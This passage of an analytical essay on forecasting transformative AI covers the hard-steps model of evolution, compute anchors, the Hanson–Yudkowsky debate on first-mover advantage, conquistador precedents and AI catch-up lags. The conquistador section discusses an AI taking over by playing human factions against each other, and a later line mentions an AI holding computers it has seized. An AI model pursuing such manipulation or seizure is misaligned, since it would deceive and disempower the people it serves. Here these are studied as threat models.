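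Moravec relied heavily on animals whose intelligence evolved separately from ours. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless have good memories, communicate by sight and use tools. The line leading to crows split from ours about 300 million years ago, and a captive crow called Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, may be comparable to great apes in tool use and empathy. Evolving learning, memory and tool use from a worm's nerves therefore can't have taken extraordinary luck, unless the worm already had some improbable feature that made these abilities likely to evolve.

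Nervous systems like ours could depend on some obscure feature, very unlikely to arise, of the worm from which humans and octopuses both descend. Eyes have this kind of shared origin. They evolved in many lineages and look very different in people, octopuses and flies, yet all of them use the same family of light-sensitive proteins and some of the same controlling genes, inherited from a common ancestor. An octopus's brain might also work in a way that never leads to human-level thought, however much evolution enlarges it, just as chess programs beat every human player using methods that are of little use for anything else.

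The largest gap is at human-level intelligence, which only one species has reached. This is weak evidence that the last stage was hard to evolve, because the first species to reach that level may usually prevent a second. People have driven many animals to extinction and taken over the role of dominant tool-user.

### Why the timing of unlikely steps looks so regular

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter found another kind of evidence in the timing of human evolution. Intelligence took some four or five billion years to appear on Earth, roughly as long as the Sun will keep the planet habitable. The physics of stars has no obvious connection with the speed of evolution, so the two times could easily have differed by a factor of a million.

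Carter compared the time intelligence typically takes to evolve with the lifetime of a star. If evolution is much faster, we should have appeared early. If the two times are about equal, that is an odd coincidence. If evolution is far slower, most planets never produce intelligence, but the few that do tend to produce it late, as happened here. Carter preferred the third explanation and proposed that our evolution had depended on a few *hard steps*, changes so unlikely that the expected wait for each is far longer than the time available.

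Hanson later illustrated the statistics with a lock-picking example, which Shulman and Bostrom quote. Someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. On average the easiest lock takes 36 seconds and the others take 6 minutes, 1 hour, 10 hours and 100 hours, so most attempts fail. In one successful attempt, the easiest lock took 18 seconds and the next took 5 minutes, but the other three took 15, 17 and 19 minutes. Anyone who saw only those times could tell which locks were easy but not which was hardest.

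The mathematics is short. Let *T* be the time available and let a step have an expected wait of *τ*, much longer than *T*. Its chance of happening in any given million years is then tiny and almost constant. The chance that *n* such steps all happen, in order, by time *t* is proportional to

*t*^*n*/(*τ*_1 × *τ*_2 × … × *τ*_*n*).

The waits appear only in the denominator, so they determine how rarely a planet succeeds but drop out once we consider only the successes. On those planets the steps fall like *n* points dropped at random on a line of length *T*, dividing it into *n* + 1 gaps with an average length of *T*/(*n* + 1) each. The last gap is the time left after the final step.

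For two steps, Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, gives the exact distribution. The probability of taking *t*_1 for the first and *t*_2 for the second is proportional to

e^(−*t*_1/*τ*_1 − *t*_2/*τ*_2)

whenever *t*_1 + *t*_2 is less than *T*, and is zero otherwise. Take *T* as 6 billion years, with expected waits of 60 billion years for the first step and 6,000 billion for the second. Only about one planet in 20,000 completes both in time. On those planets the first step takes 1.97 billion years on average and the second takes 2.02 billion, both very close to *T*/3. The second step is a hundred times less likely, yet it takes only 50 million years longer. If it were a million times harder still, successful planets would be a million times rarer and the average times would barely change.

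The leftover time therefore gives a rough estimate of how many hard steps there were. Carter at first assumed that the Earth would stay habitable until the Sun ran short of fuel in about five billion years, which implied one or two hard steps. Later climate models suggested that the brightening Sun would end complex life in only about a billion years. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), Carter raised his estimate to between four and eight, with five the best fit if all of our evolution took place on Earth and six if life began on Mars.

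Carter's six candidates were the origin of life, photosynthesising bacteria, complex cells, sex, animals, and people. The middle four come from Schopf's account of the fossils, which Hanson used against Yudkowsky the following year. The gaps between successive steps in these four are 0.6 to 1.3 billion years, close to the even spacing the model predicts. I wouldn't make much of the match, because Carter admitted that the random scatter in each date should be at least as large as the average gap, and sex may be hundreds of millions of years older than he assumed.

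The model is better at ruling out large numbers of hard steps. If a planet completes *n* hard steps within its habitable time, the probability that it finishes within the first fraction *f* of that time is *f*^*n*. Earth had used about 80% of its habitable time when people appeared. With seven hard steps, about 21% of successful planets would finish that early, but with fifty, only about one in 70,000 would.

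The same reasoning also applies to the recent past, which matters most for AI. If there were six hard steps and the last was the human mind, the chance that any of the other five also fell within the seven million years since our split from chimpanzees is under 1%. So human evolution probably didn't need a long run of lucky accidents, though it may have needed one, and the timing doesn't limit how unlikely that one was.

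Shulman and Bostrom describe a further kind of luck that wouldn't show up in the dates of evolutionary events. Nervous systems might evolve quickly on most planets but usually in a form that can't be developed into human-level minds, and the first form to appear might take over and keep better ones out. Most planets would then never produce human-level minds, and those that did would show no unusual delay. AI developers could get stuck on a poor design in the same way, though they are better than evolution at abandoning one.

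### What life's early start can tell us

People have most often applied this reasoning to the origin of life. That step matters less for AI than the later ones, since building a mind doesn't require building a cell, but researchers have studied it most carefully to work out what can be inferred from a single date.

Life appeared soon after the Earth had oceans, which seems to suggest that it starts easily. In Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, the two astrophysicists measured how strong that evidence is. Suppose life had to begin within some window for people to have evolved by now, and it actually began within the first part of that window. If life starts easily, an early start is almost certain. If it is extremely unlikely, its one occurrence could fall anywhere in the window with equal chance. The early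 start therefore favours easy life by a factor of

(length of the window)/(longest time life could have taken).

In the optimistic case, life took at most 0.2 billion years to appear out of a possible 3 billion, a factor of 15. But if evolution needs 3.1 billion years to get from the first life to people, and the oldest firm evidence of life is younger than this case assumes, the figures become 0.8 out of 0.9 billion and the factor falls to 1.1. Many statisticians call evidence strong only if the factor is at least 10.

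Spiegel and Turner then tried several starting assumptions about how likely life was to arise. Two of them, one favouring high rates and the other low rates, hardly changed after accounting for life's early start on Earth. The researchers concluded that this early start should encourage people who hope for life elsewhere, but is consistent with life being extremely rare. A second, independent origin, on Mars for example, would be much better evidence that life is common, because our existence doesn't require one.

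David Kipping, an astronomer at Columbia University, treated the time needed to evolve intelligence as unknown too, instead of choosing a value for it. In 2020 he found odds of at least 2.8 to 1 that life starts quickly, based on undisputed microfossils, or 8.7 to 1 based on disputed traces of carbon from 4.1 billion years ago. He found odds of only 3 to 2 that intelligence is rare, which is very weak evidence.

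*Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025) found that the new date for the last universal common ancestor, about 4.2 billion years ago, raised the odds that life starts quickly on Earth-like planets to 13:1. The minimum odds are *T*/(2*t*), where *T* is 5.3 billion years of habitable time and *t* is the 0.2 billion years between the first oceans and that ancestor. The odds stay at 10:1 or above for any lifespan of the biosphere. Kipping warned that the date may not hold up, and that planets with conditions like the early Earth's may be rare.

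His "minimum" also depends on treating everything between the first life and people as a single step. When there are more hard steps, the first one tends to come earlier, so an early start is less surprising even if life is very unlikely. With six hard steps in all and the same dates, the odds are just under 5 to 1.

People also have to combine odds like these with what they believed beforehand. Someone who thought slow life a thousand times as likely as fast life should still think it about 77 times as likely after evidence that favors fast life by 13 to 1.

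There are serious reasons to start out that pessimistic. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a protein, a chain that has to fold into a particular shape to work. A chain of 300 units has more than 10^285 possible shapes, so a random search would never find the right one. Proteins in living things fold within seconds because evolution has selected chains that do, but there was no such selection before life began.

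They extended the calculation to four transitions (life, complex cells, sex and intelligence). They started by assuming that the expected wait for each was equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude, from the time a bacterium takes to divide up to enormously long periods. They concluded that the expected waits probably exceed the Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude.

This result depends a good deal on the starting assumption. For *n* equally hard steps, the likelihood of the observed dates levels off at *n*!/*T*^*n* as the expected waits grow, instead of falling to zero. The fossils therefore provide no basis for distinguishing a wait of a trillion years from one of 10^100 years, and raising the upper limit of the initial range puts more probability on very long waits. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the bounds is a substantive assumption.

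The suggestion most relevant to AI is that language may have been extraordinarily unlikely to evolve. Some linguists think it arose suddenly, which could have been very improbable if it needed a particular combination of genetic changes that were useless one at a time. Others think selection built it gradually, as it did the eye. The slow growth of the human brain fits the gradual view better, but skulls provide little evidence about how grammar evolved.

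### Whether there were any hard steps

Carter rejected the idea that intelligence evolves easily, because he could see no reason why it would then have appeared so late. Geologists can offer several reasons. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) propose in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that there were no hard steps, and that each change came once conditions on the Earth's surface allowed it.

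Oxygen is their main example. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level, and open fires need about 88%. The air reached those levels permanently only about 400 million years ago, so people could not have lived on Earth for the first 91% of its history, however easily intelligence evolves. Complex cells and animals needed much less oxygen, but they still probably could not have appeared during roughly the first half of that history.

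Carter had considered this objection in 2007 and replied that living things had produced the oxygen, so its late rise might have been the result of a hard step. Mills and colleagues think that once bacteria could release oxygen by photosynthesis, a breathable atmosphere may have been only a matter of time. They concede that if the rise of oxygen was a fluke, the hard-step model would still hold in a geological form.

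The other evidence for hard steps is that each seems to have happened only once, but a step may also have happened in small groups that died out and left no trace. About 100 million years ago, an amoeba called *Paulinella* turned a captured bacterium into a permanent organ for photosynthesis. Biologists had long thought that only one line of complex cells, the one that led to all plants, had done anything so similar. *Paulinella* has three known photosynthetic species, compared with about half a million species of land plants. If it had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that the event had happened twice.

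An event that happened only once was not necessarily unlikely, because the first success may prevent later ones. For example, established bacteria would have eaten or outcompeted any new form of life, and the oxygen they released destroyed the conditions in which life began.

Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted Carter, but they propose a test: looking for oxygen in the atmospheres of other planets. If Mills and colleagues are right, old Earth-like planets should commonly have oxygen, but few will if photosynthesis or the rise of oxygen was a hard step.

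The two models differ greatly in what they imply about alien life, but much less in what they imply about AI. Suppose the window in which people could evolve opened 400 million years ago and will close in about a billion years, so that we arrived 29% of the way through it. With one hard step inside the window, 29% of the planets that produce intelligent life would do so at least this early, compared with only about 2% if there were three. So in this model too, there were probably few hard steps while complex brains were evolving. Any luck involved in oxygen or the first cell doesn't matter for AI, because engineers don't have to repeat those steps.

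### What it would cost to repeat evolution

Some people have tried to estimate, from the computation that evolution used, how much engineers might need to build a mind. If engineers know of no better method, they could in principle run an artificial version of evolution on computers until it produces a mind.

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used two such estimates among the six in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020). Her *evolution anchor* counts all the computation in the nervous systems of our ancestors and their contemporaries. She assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at a time, each with a nervous system about as powerful as a small worm's, which does 10^4 operations a second. Over a billion years, or about 3 × 10^16 seconds, that makes roughly 10^41 operations. She gave this anchor a weight of 10%. Her *lifetime anchor* counts only the computation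 one brain does while a person grows up. At 10^15 operations a second for about 30 years, or a billion seconds, the total is 10^24 operations. She gave this anchor a weight of 5%.

| | Evolution anchor | Lifetime anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | About 10^41 | About 10^24 |
| What developers must already have | A way of testing candidate minds | A learning method about as good as the brain's |
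| What training has to supply | Everything that evolution discovered since the first nervous systems | Only what a child learns |
| Where luck in evolution matters | It raises the expected cost of the search | It makes the learning method harder to find |

The two figures differ by a factor of 10^17, which shows how much it matters whether somebody already has the right learning method.

Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar calculation in 2012, based on insects. They assumed that the world's animals have 10^25 neurons in total, and estimated that simulating a billion years of them in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second. The lower figure seems to be a mistake, because the least demanding neuron simulation they mention, at about one operation a second per neuron, gives 10^34. Running at that speed for a year takes 3 × 10^41 operations, very close to Cotra's figure.

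They thought engineers could save a great deal of computation by avoiding evolution's waste, but they couldn't say whether the saving would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Their estimate also left out the computation needed to simulate the animals' bodies and surroundings, which already existed in nature. If artificial minds needed a realistic world to develop in, simulating it could take far more computation than simulating the neurons.

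Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). His main objection was that machines, brains and evolution use computation differently, so the amount one needs is weak evidence of how much another needs. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody concludes from this that the first human-level AI will too. He also noted that Moravec had compared computers with brains in 1988 and forecast human-level machines by about 2010.

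Karnofsky, who had commissioned Cotra's work, replied that the anchors were meant to bound the answer, not pinpoint it. That is a fair defence of the evolution anchor in particular. Yudkowsky's point about different machines is a good reason to distrust 10^41 as a best guess, but a weaker reason to reject it as an upper bound, since a cleverer method would need less computation.

The selection effect is a better reason to doubt that 10^41 operations is a ceiling, because that figure is what evolution used on a planet where it succeeded. If evolution gets from the first nervous systems to human-level minds on only one planet in a thousand, engineers who copied it should expect to need a thousand attempts, or 10^44 operations. If the odds were one in 10^1000, they could never do it. Luck before the first nervous systems doesn't change the estimate, which only includes operations from that point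 on. Octopuses and crows evolved their intelligence separately from humans, so much of the evolution after that point probably didn't require great luck. The last part, from animals of that kind to people, may have.

The lifetime anchor avoids this problem in one respect, since a brain uses the same amount of computation however unlikely it was to evolve. But it assumes that developers have a learning method as good as the brain's. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, roughly twenty times the lifetime figure, yet GPT-4 could not do most human jobs. Researchers' learning method was evidently less efficient than the brain's, or suited to different tasks.

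The current abilities of AI systems are better evidence for the third premise than anything in the fossil record. People would exist to ask the question even if their machines had never learned to write software, so no selection effect hides the failures. But this evidence covers only the abilities machines have acquired, and a forecaster still has to judge how hard the remaining ones are.

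## Whether the first to change keeps the gains

In both of Yudkowsky's precedents, one lineage kept nearly all the gains. All known life descends from the early replicators, and chimpanzees got no share of what humans invented. In the dialogue *Surprised by Brains*, Skeptic can't see why chimpanzees should be left out, since they share 95% of their genes with the talking apes and so should be 95% as good at trading ideas. He also cites David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which says that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is worse at everything. Believer answers that the effort of explaining an idea to a chimpanzee will exceed the value of anything the chimpanzee can offer in return.

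Believer is right that Ricardo's law has a limit. It leaves out the cost of trading and doesn't guarantee that the weaker party will earn enough to live on. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960, because tractors and lorries had made most of them not worth the cost of feeding.

Hanson gave a different explanation in the comments. Genes rarely cross between species, so a better brain could spread only if its owners multiplied and displaced others. Ideas also spread by imitation and conversation, so people can benefit from ideas that others had first. He asked what would stop AI's advances from spreading the same way. Yudkowsky replied that even if AIs traded improvements, a person could not install a better cortex. Hanson then asked why one AI's discoveries would not soon reach other AIs, and why that AI would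 use them for war when it could trade.

Hanson asked whether one AI would outrun the others, while Yudkowsky also asked whether AIs together would outrun people. If advances leak quickly among AIs, Hanson is right that no single AI would outrun the rest, but AIs together could still outrun people, as humans outran chimpanzees.

### The odds in 2008

In posts that he and Yudkowsky reprint, Hanson puts the chance of one hand-coded AI suddenly becoming overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%, and thinks Yudkowsky puts it at over 10%. The gap is large, but one good argument could close it, since evidence that favoured a sudden takeover by 11 to 1 would move someone from 1% to 10%.

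The event is also narrow, since it excludes a monopoly that grows slowly and any takeover by emulations of human brains, which Hanson expected to arrive before hand-coded AI. Today's leading models are neither emulations nor hand-coded, because they learn most of their abilities from data. The disagreement doesn't depend on the word "hand-coded", which Hanson dropped when he restated his view after his 2011 debate with Yudkowsky. *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* quotes him as finding it "quite unlikely" that an architectural innovation could take one team from tiny to ruling the world within a few weeks.

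Hanson's main example was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate hypertext, video conferencing and shared editing to a thousand professionals. Hanson thought this was about as good a start as a self-improving team could have, yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

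Yudkowsky attributed the difference between Engelbart and the two successful takeovers to "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. The mouse made Engelbart's engineers a little more productive but didn't change their brains. The distinction is fair, but it leaves Yudkowsky without an example of a small human team that succeeded this way, and Hanson couldn't recall one either.

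Hanson listed fifteen factors that affect how far ahead the winner of a competition finishes, and Yudkowsky accepted all of them. A winner gains more when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when each victory makes the next one easier. It gains less when rivals can see what it is doing, share its technical standards, or sell it the parts it needs. Hanson thought history showed that leaks to rivals had become more important over time.

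### Whether winners have been taking less

In *History of Transition Inequality*, a blog post of June 2008, Hanson described how a probably tiny lineage of many-celled organisms came to dominate the metabolism of life on Earth. He also wrote that later waves of people leaving Africa almost completely displaced earlier ones. The next day, on Overcoming Bias, he argued that the advantage of going first had shrunk with each transition, for three reasons:

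- each doubling of the population or economy has taken fewer generations, which leaves the leaders less time to outbreed everyone else;
- people have become better at sharing information;
- larger regions have become interdependent, so a small group finds it harder to displace its neighbours.

The first reason works well for people. If a generation is 25 years, the economy took about 9,000 generations to double under foraging and 36 under farming, and it takes less than one under industry. But Hanson admitted that this reason depends on the length of a generation. If an AI could copy itself in an hour and the economy doubled every month, each doubling would last about 700 generations, and the first reason would favour the leader again.

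Geneticists have since tested his claim about displacement. People whose ancestors lived outside Africa get about 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals, so "almost completely" is about right. Liming Li and colleagues (2024) estimated that Neanderthals had earlier got 2.5 to 3.7% of their own DNA from modern humans. Sharing an advantage helps those who are behind only if it reaches them faster than the leaders spread. If modern humans had some genetic advantage, a little interbreeding did not pass it on in time to save the Neanderthals.

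Farming fits Hanson's account less well than he thought, at least in Europe. Ancient DNA shows that farmers from Anatolia, in modern Turkey, moved across the continent and largely replaced the foragers. Mark Lipson and colleagues (2017) found that local foragers in Hungary, Germany and Spain contributed roughly a tenth or less of the earliest farmers' ancestry, and perhaps a fifth to a quarter of farmers' ancestry a couple of thousand years later. In Anatolia, by contrast, the foragers seem to have taken up farming. Michal Feldman and colleagues (2019) found that early farmers there got about 90% of their ancestry from the area's earlier inhabitants.

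Farming also began independently in China, Mexico, the Andes and New Guinea. Because several lineages had found the same advance, no single one could take the whole world. Independent invention may therefore have limited the winners' share as much as leaks did. The first farmers also didn't always keep their gains. Iñigo Olalde and colleagues (2018) found that newcomers with ancestry from the eastern European steppe replaced about 90% of Britain's gene pool within a few centuries of 2500 BC.

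Hanson claimed that Britain started the Industrial Revolution but did not gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe. The economic historian Paul Bairoch (1982) estimated each country's share of world manufacturing. The early figures are rough, but the changes in share are too large to be errors.

| Country | 1800 | 1860 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 4% | 20% | 19% |
| Germany | 4% | 5% | 13% |
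| United States | 1% | 7% | 24% |
| China | 33% | 20% | 6% |
| India | 20% | 9% | 2% |

In 1860, Britain had about 2% of the world's people and a fifth of its manufacturing, four times as much as Germany. Anyone judging then would have rejected Hanson's claim about Britain. But by 1900 the United States had overtaken Britain and Germany was catching up, so the national lead lasted about a century. The other half of his claim, that Western Europe gained greatly relative to outsiders, is much better supported. China and India's combined share of world manufacturing fell from over half to 8%. Britain's own share shrank, but it is much less clear that the same happened to the group of countries that copied it early.

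Britain tried to keep its industrial technology from spreading abroad by banning skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricting machinery exports until 1843. But Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in an English cotton mill, memorized the designs, left for America in 1789, and soon had similar machines running in Rhode Island.

### A few hundred soldiers

A small group's share of the economy is a poor guide to what it could take by force. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) used three conquerors to argue that one AI might take over the world with only a modest lead. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and two years later the Aztec capital fell. Francisco Pizarro arrived in the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took its emperor hostage. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand men, seized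 ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, sometimes from enemies who had more cannon than he did.

Kokotajlo doubted that weapons explain this. He didn't think 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home. He guessed that the invaders' other advantage was experience. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had spent a century building forts around Africa. Their victims could capture swords but couldn't quickly gain that experience. Manco Inca, who led a revolt against the Spanish in Peru, destroyed four columns of reinforcements but could not retake the capital.

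Matthew Barnett and other readers replied that disease explained much of the conquistadors' success. Smallpox swept through Mexico during the war, and Pizarro reached the Incas during both a plague and a civil war. Kokotajlo at first conceded that his lesson might apply only in "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said again that further reading had not changed his overall opinion.

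He relied heavily on Albuquerque, who had no plague or civil war to help him. But Albuquerque is the weakest of the three as a precedent for takeover, since he wanted ports and didn't conquer the empires behind them. His plan also partly failed, because he couldn't take Aden in 1513 and so never closed the Red Sea to other traders.

Kokotajlo denied choosing only successes and thought there had been few failures, but several expeditions failed. Pánfilo de Narváez marched about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and four survived. A Chinese fleet defeated the Portuguese near Hong Kong in 1521. The successes still show that a small group can defeat a far larger one, but the success rate would be much lower if such failures were counted.

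The conquests do count against the idea that nobody can take over without first having more power than everyone else combined. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, whom the Spanish later betrayed. Kokotajlo imagined an AI doing something similar by advising one human faction against another until the AI was the real ruler. Such an AI could take over without a big technological lead, though only if a great many people trusted it.

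### How quickly others catch up in AI

In these cases, the outcome depended largely on how soon the losing side could acquire what gave the winners their advantage. Researchers have now measured how soon this happens in AI.

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Capabilities Index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI counted 17 models that held the lead between then and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as much fiercer competition, with faster but smaller jumps from one leader to the next.

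Lee's count makes leads look shorter than they were, partly because it treats a company replacing its own top model as a change of leader. OpenAI's o1-mini took the lead in September 2024 and lost it 96 days later to OpenAI's o1, which led for another 98 days, so the company was ahead for over six months without a break. Lee also counted any increase in score as a change of leader, even one too small to be statistically reliable.

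A second measure is how long open models, whose trained parameters anybody can download, take to match the leading models. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson, also of Epoch AI, put the average lag at four months in the first five months of 2026, up from three months between 2023 and October 2025. They counted an open model as having caught up unless the closed one was significantly better. When they required the open model to score higher, the lag was six months. The average gap of 8 points also implies a lag of about six months, since the best score has been rising by about 15 points a year.

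Other estimates of the lag vary, but they are also in months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months, when the best closed model was well ahead of both. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4, but the first really capable open reasoning model came four months after OpenAI's first. *How far behind are open models?* found that public benchmarks understate the lag by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, which developers can't prepare for.

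These lags are evidence against an objection a reader made to Hanson in 2008. The reader thought AI would produce more inequality than farming or industry did because a developer can keep its code on its own server, where nobody can take it apart. Developers have mostly kept their code on their servers, but others have still reproduced what it does. They can hire people who know the methods, read published research, or train a model on a stronger model's answers (*distillation*).

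Whether a lag of four months is short depends on how fast the leader is growing. Suppose a leader doubles its output every *d* years while everyone else stands still, and the others copy its advance after *L* years. By then the leader has gained on them by a factor of

2^(*L*/*d*),

and it keeps that advantage if they all grow at the same rate afterwards.

| Advance | Delay before it reached others | Leader's doubling time | Leader's relative gain |
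|---|---|---|---|
| Farming, from the Near East to Britain | About 5,000 years | 900 years | 47-fold |
| Industry, from Britain to its neighbours | About 50 years | 35 years | 2.7-fold |
| AI, at the world's present growth rate | 4 months | 23 years | 1% |
| AI, if the leader doubles every month | 4 months | 1 month | 16-fold |

The first two rows are only illustrations, because farmers ran out of land and Britain's neighbours were also growing. But they do support Hanson in one respect, since copying sped up more than growth did. From farming to industry, the doubling time fell by a factor of about 26, while the delay before others copied fell by a factor of 100.

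His forecast requires copying to keep pace with growth again. If the doubling time fell from 23 years to one month, the others would have to copy each advance within about 11 hours to limit the leader's gain to 1%. AI researchers working for the followers might reproduce an idea that quickly, but they could not obtain the chips needed to use it within 11 hours. Yudkowsky also pointed out that an AI that had already seized other people's computers could defend them against later arrivals.

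Developers can also lengthen the delay by restricting who uses their best models. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing had been using the model to find and fix bugs before its public release. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos. As far as these figures show, the partners used their early access for defence, but someone with the same head start could have kept the vulnerabilities secret and exploited them.

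Restricted access to a model also makes distillation harder, because outsiders can't query it and train on its answers. And it hides the size of the lead. Edwards and Emberson warn that their four-month estimate may be too low because companies don't always release their most capable models. A company could be pulling away from the rest by using an unreleased model for its own research, and still appear only a few weeks ahead on a public index.

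## How the choice of reference class moves the date

Anyone who uses history to date the next transition has to decide what to count. Forecasters have counted doublings of world output, famous events, years of failed attempts, and computer operations. Depending on the choice, much the same history gives dates from 1963 to beyond the year 5000.

### Counting doublings

Hanson's growth modes can supply a date as well as a speed. In his IEEE Spectrum article, he counted nine doublings under foraging, seven under farming and, by 2008, ten under industry. If industry lasts about as many doublings as the two earlier eras, the next transition is overdue. When he compared industry with the 16 doublings of brain growth instead, he got a date of about 2075.

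Six more doublings at 15 years each would have taken until 2098, so Hanson presumably reached that date by also assuming that growth would speed up first. At the pace forecast for 2026, a doubling every 23 years, they would take until 2146.

Hanson had already shown in 2000 how much such dates vary. He asked when the industrial era would end if it matched an earlier era and got a different answer for each model and each rule of counting.

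| What the industrial era has to match | Plain sum of growth modes | Hanson's preferred model |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in total output during an earlier human era | 1963, 2032 or 2066 | 1976 or 1996 |
| Growth during the era of brains | 2162 | 2072 |
| Growth of the newest mode alone, during an earlier human era | – | 2067 or 2075 |
| Growth of the newest mode alone, during the era of brains | – | 2120 |

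Three of the ten dates had already passed when he published them. If the eras match, the transition should have happened by then, so a forecaster has to drop those cases or treat the length of an era as partly random.

Ege Erdil took the second course in *Phase transitions and AGI*. In the version he preferred, an era is equally likely to end at any point in its growth, but nobody knows how likely. He estimated this from the 8.9 and 7.5 doublings of the two finished eras and the ten doublings so far in the present one. The probability that the present era ends within the next *d* doublings is then

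1 − (26.4/(26.4 + *d*))²,

where 26.4 is the total number of doublings observed and the exponent is the number of finished eras. For two more doublings it gives 14%. At Erdil's rate of 20 years per doubling, that is the chance of a transition by about 2066. The probability reaches a half after about eleven doublings, around 2245. Erdil also mentioned a median of seven doublings, but that comes from a simpler calculation with a fixed chance of 10% per doubling.

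Erdil also tried a distribution that makes very long eras more likely. With the same three numbers, its median is about 175 more doublings, or 3,500 years, by which time output would be more than 10^52 times today's. He distrusted this version because so much growth may be physically impossible. He was probably right, but he had to rely on physics because two finished eras can't show which distribution is correct.

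Erdil didn't count today's ordinary growth against an early transition, because past transitions had come with less than half a doubling's notice. He calculated that expecting one within two doublings would be justified by other evidence about six times as likely if a transition were that close as if it were not, and he thought progress in AI fell far short of that. But a factor of six is not enormous. Evidence that people would see 60% of the time before an early transition and 10% of the time otherwise would be enough. Someone impressed by AI's progress since he wrote could keep his model and still expect a transition by the 2060s.

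### Extending a trend

Roodman fitted one accelerating curve to world output, and in his preferred version the median year in which output reaches infinity is 2047. When he started the series a million years ago instead of in 10,000 BC, the median was 2041 using figures for every tenth year after 1950, and 2060 using figures for every year. When he fitted population alone, it was 2175. When he fitted income per person, the typical simulated history had already reached infinity by 6600 BC.

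The date also moves as new figures arrive. With data up to 2000, Roodman's method gave a median explosion date of 2031, which was 31 years away. Adding data up to 2019 moved the median to 2047, still 28 years away. Using DeLong's output figures up to 2000, Roodman got 2022, which has passed without an explosion.

A series that starts later may give no date at all. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) points out that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, although world growth has accelerated greatly over 10,000 years. Only the longer series suggests that another acceleration is coming.

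Hanson extended a different trend in 1998. In his model, growth becomes explosive as the savings rate approaches the share of an investment's return that the investor keeps. If income per person grows at rate *g*, population at rate *n*, and people discount the future at 3% a year, the savings rate as a fraction of that share is

(*g* + *n*)/(3% + *g*).

He estimated this fraction at 34% in 1825, 50% in 1905 and 68% in 1995, a rise of about 0.2 percentage points a year. At that pace it would reach 100% around 2155, roughly the date he gave.

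The trend has since reversed because population growth has slowed. With world growth at 3.1% and population growth at about 1%, the fraction is 61%, whereas the trend implied 74% by 2026. Hanson's model may still be right about what explosive growth requires, but the trend no longer gives a date.

### Lists of great events

Other forecasters have compiled lists of great events and measured the time between them. These lists often begin with the origin of life or even earlier. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made them famous in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which predicted a "singularity" in 2045. One of his graphs used 27 milestones that the physicist Theodore Modis had collected, from the formation of the Milky Way to the Internet. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov independently compiled a list of about twenty events, from the first life to the information revolution.

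Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted curves to both lists. He took the rate of change at each event to be one divided by the number of years until the next. For Modis's list, the best fit was close to

rate = 2.054/(2029 − *t*),

where *t* is the year. The rate becomes infinite in 2029. For Panov's list, the constant was 1.886 and the date was 2027. Both curves matched the calculated rates almost perfectly, with R² (the share of the variation that a curve accounts for) at 99.9%. Korotayev noted that Kurzweil had called his curve exponential, although an exponential curve never reaches infinity at any date.

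Korotayev found the agreement striking because the compilers had no sources in common. Only one event, the origin of life 4 billion years ago, had essentially the same name and date on both lists. He concluded that evolution and history follow a single mathematical law.

People's memories could produce the same law. Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher, raised this possibility in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*. In a later essay, *2006* (2007), he showed that notable events seem to converge on about 2040. On his account, writing appeared 64 lifetimes before that date, printing appeared 16 lifetimes before it, and the Cold War ended half a lifetime before it. But he suggested that people and history books may give equal space to longer and longer stretches of the past, so that the last century gets as much room as several centuries before it.

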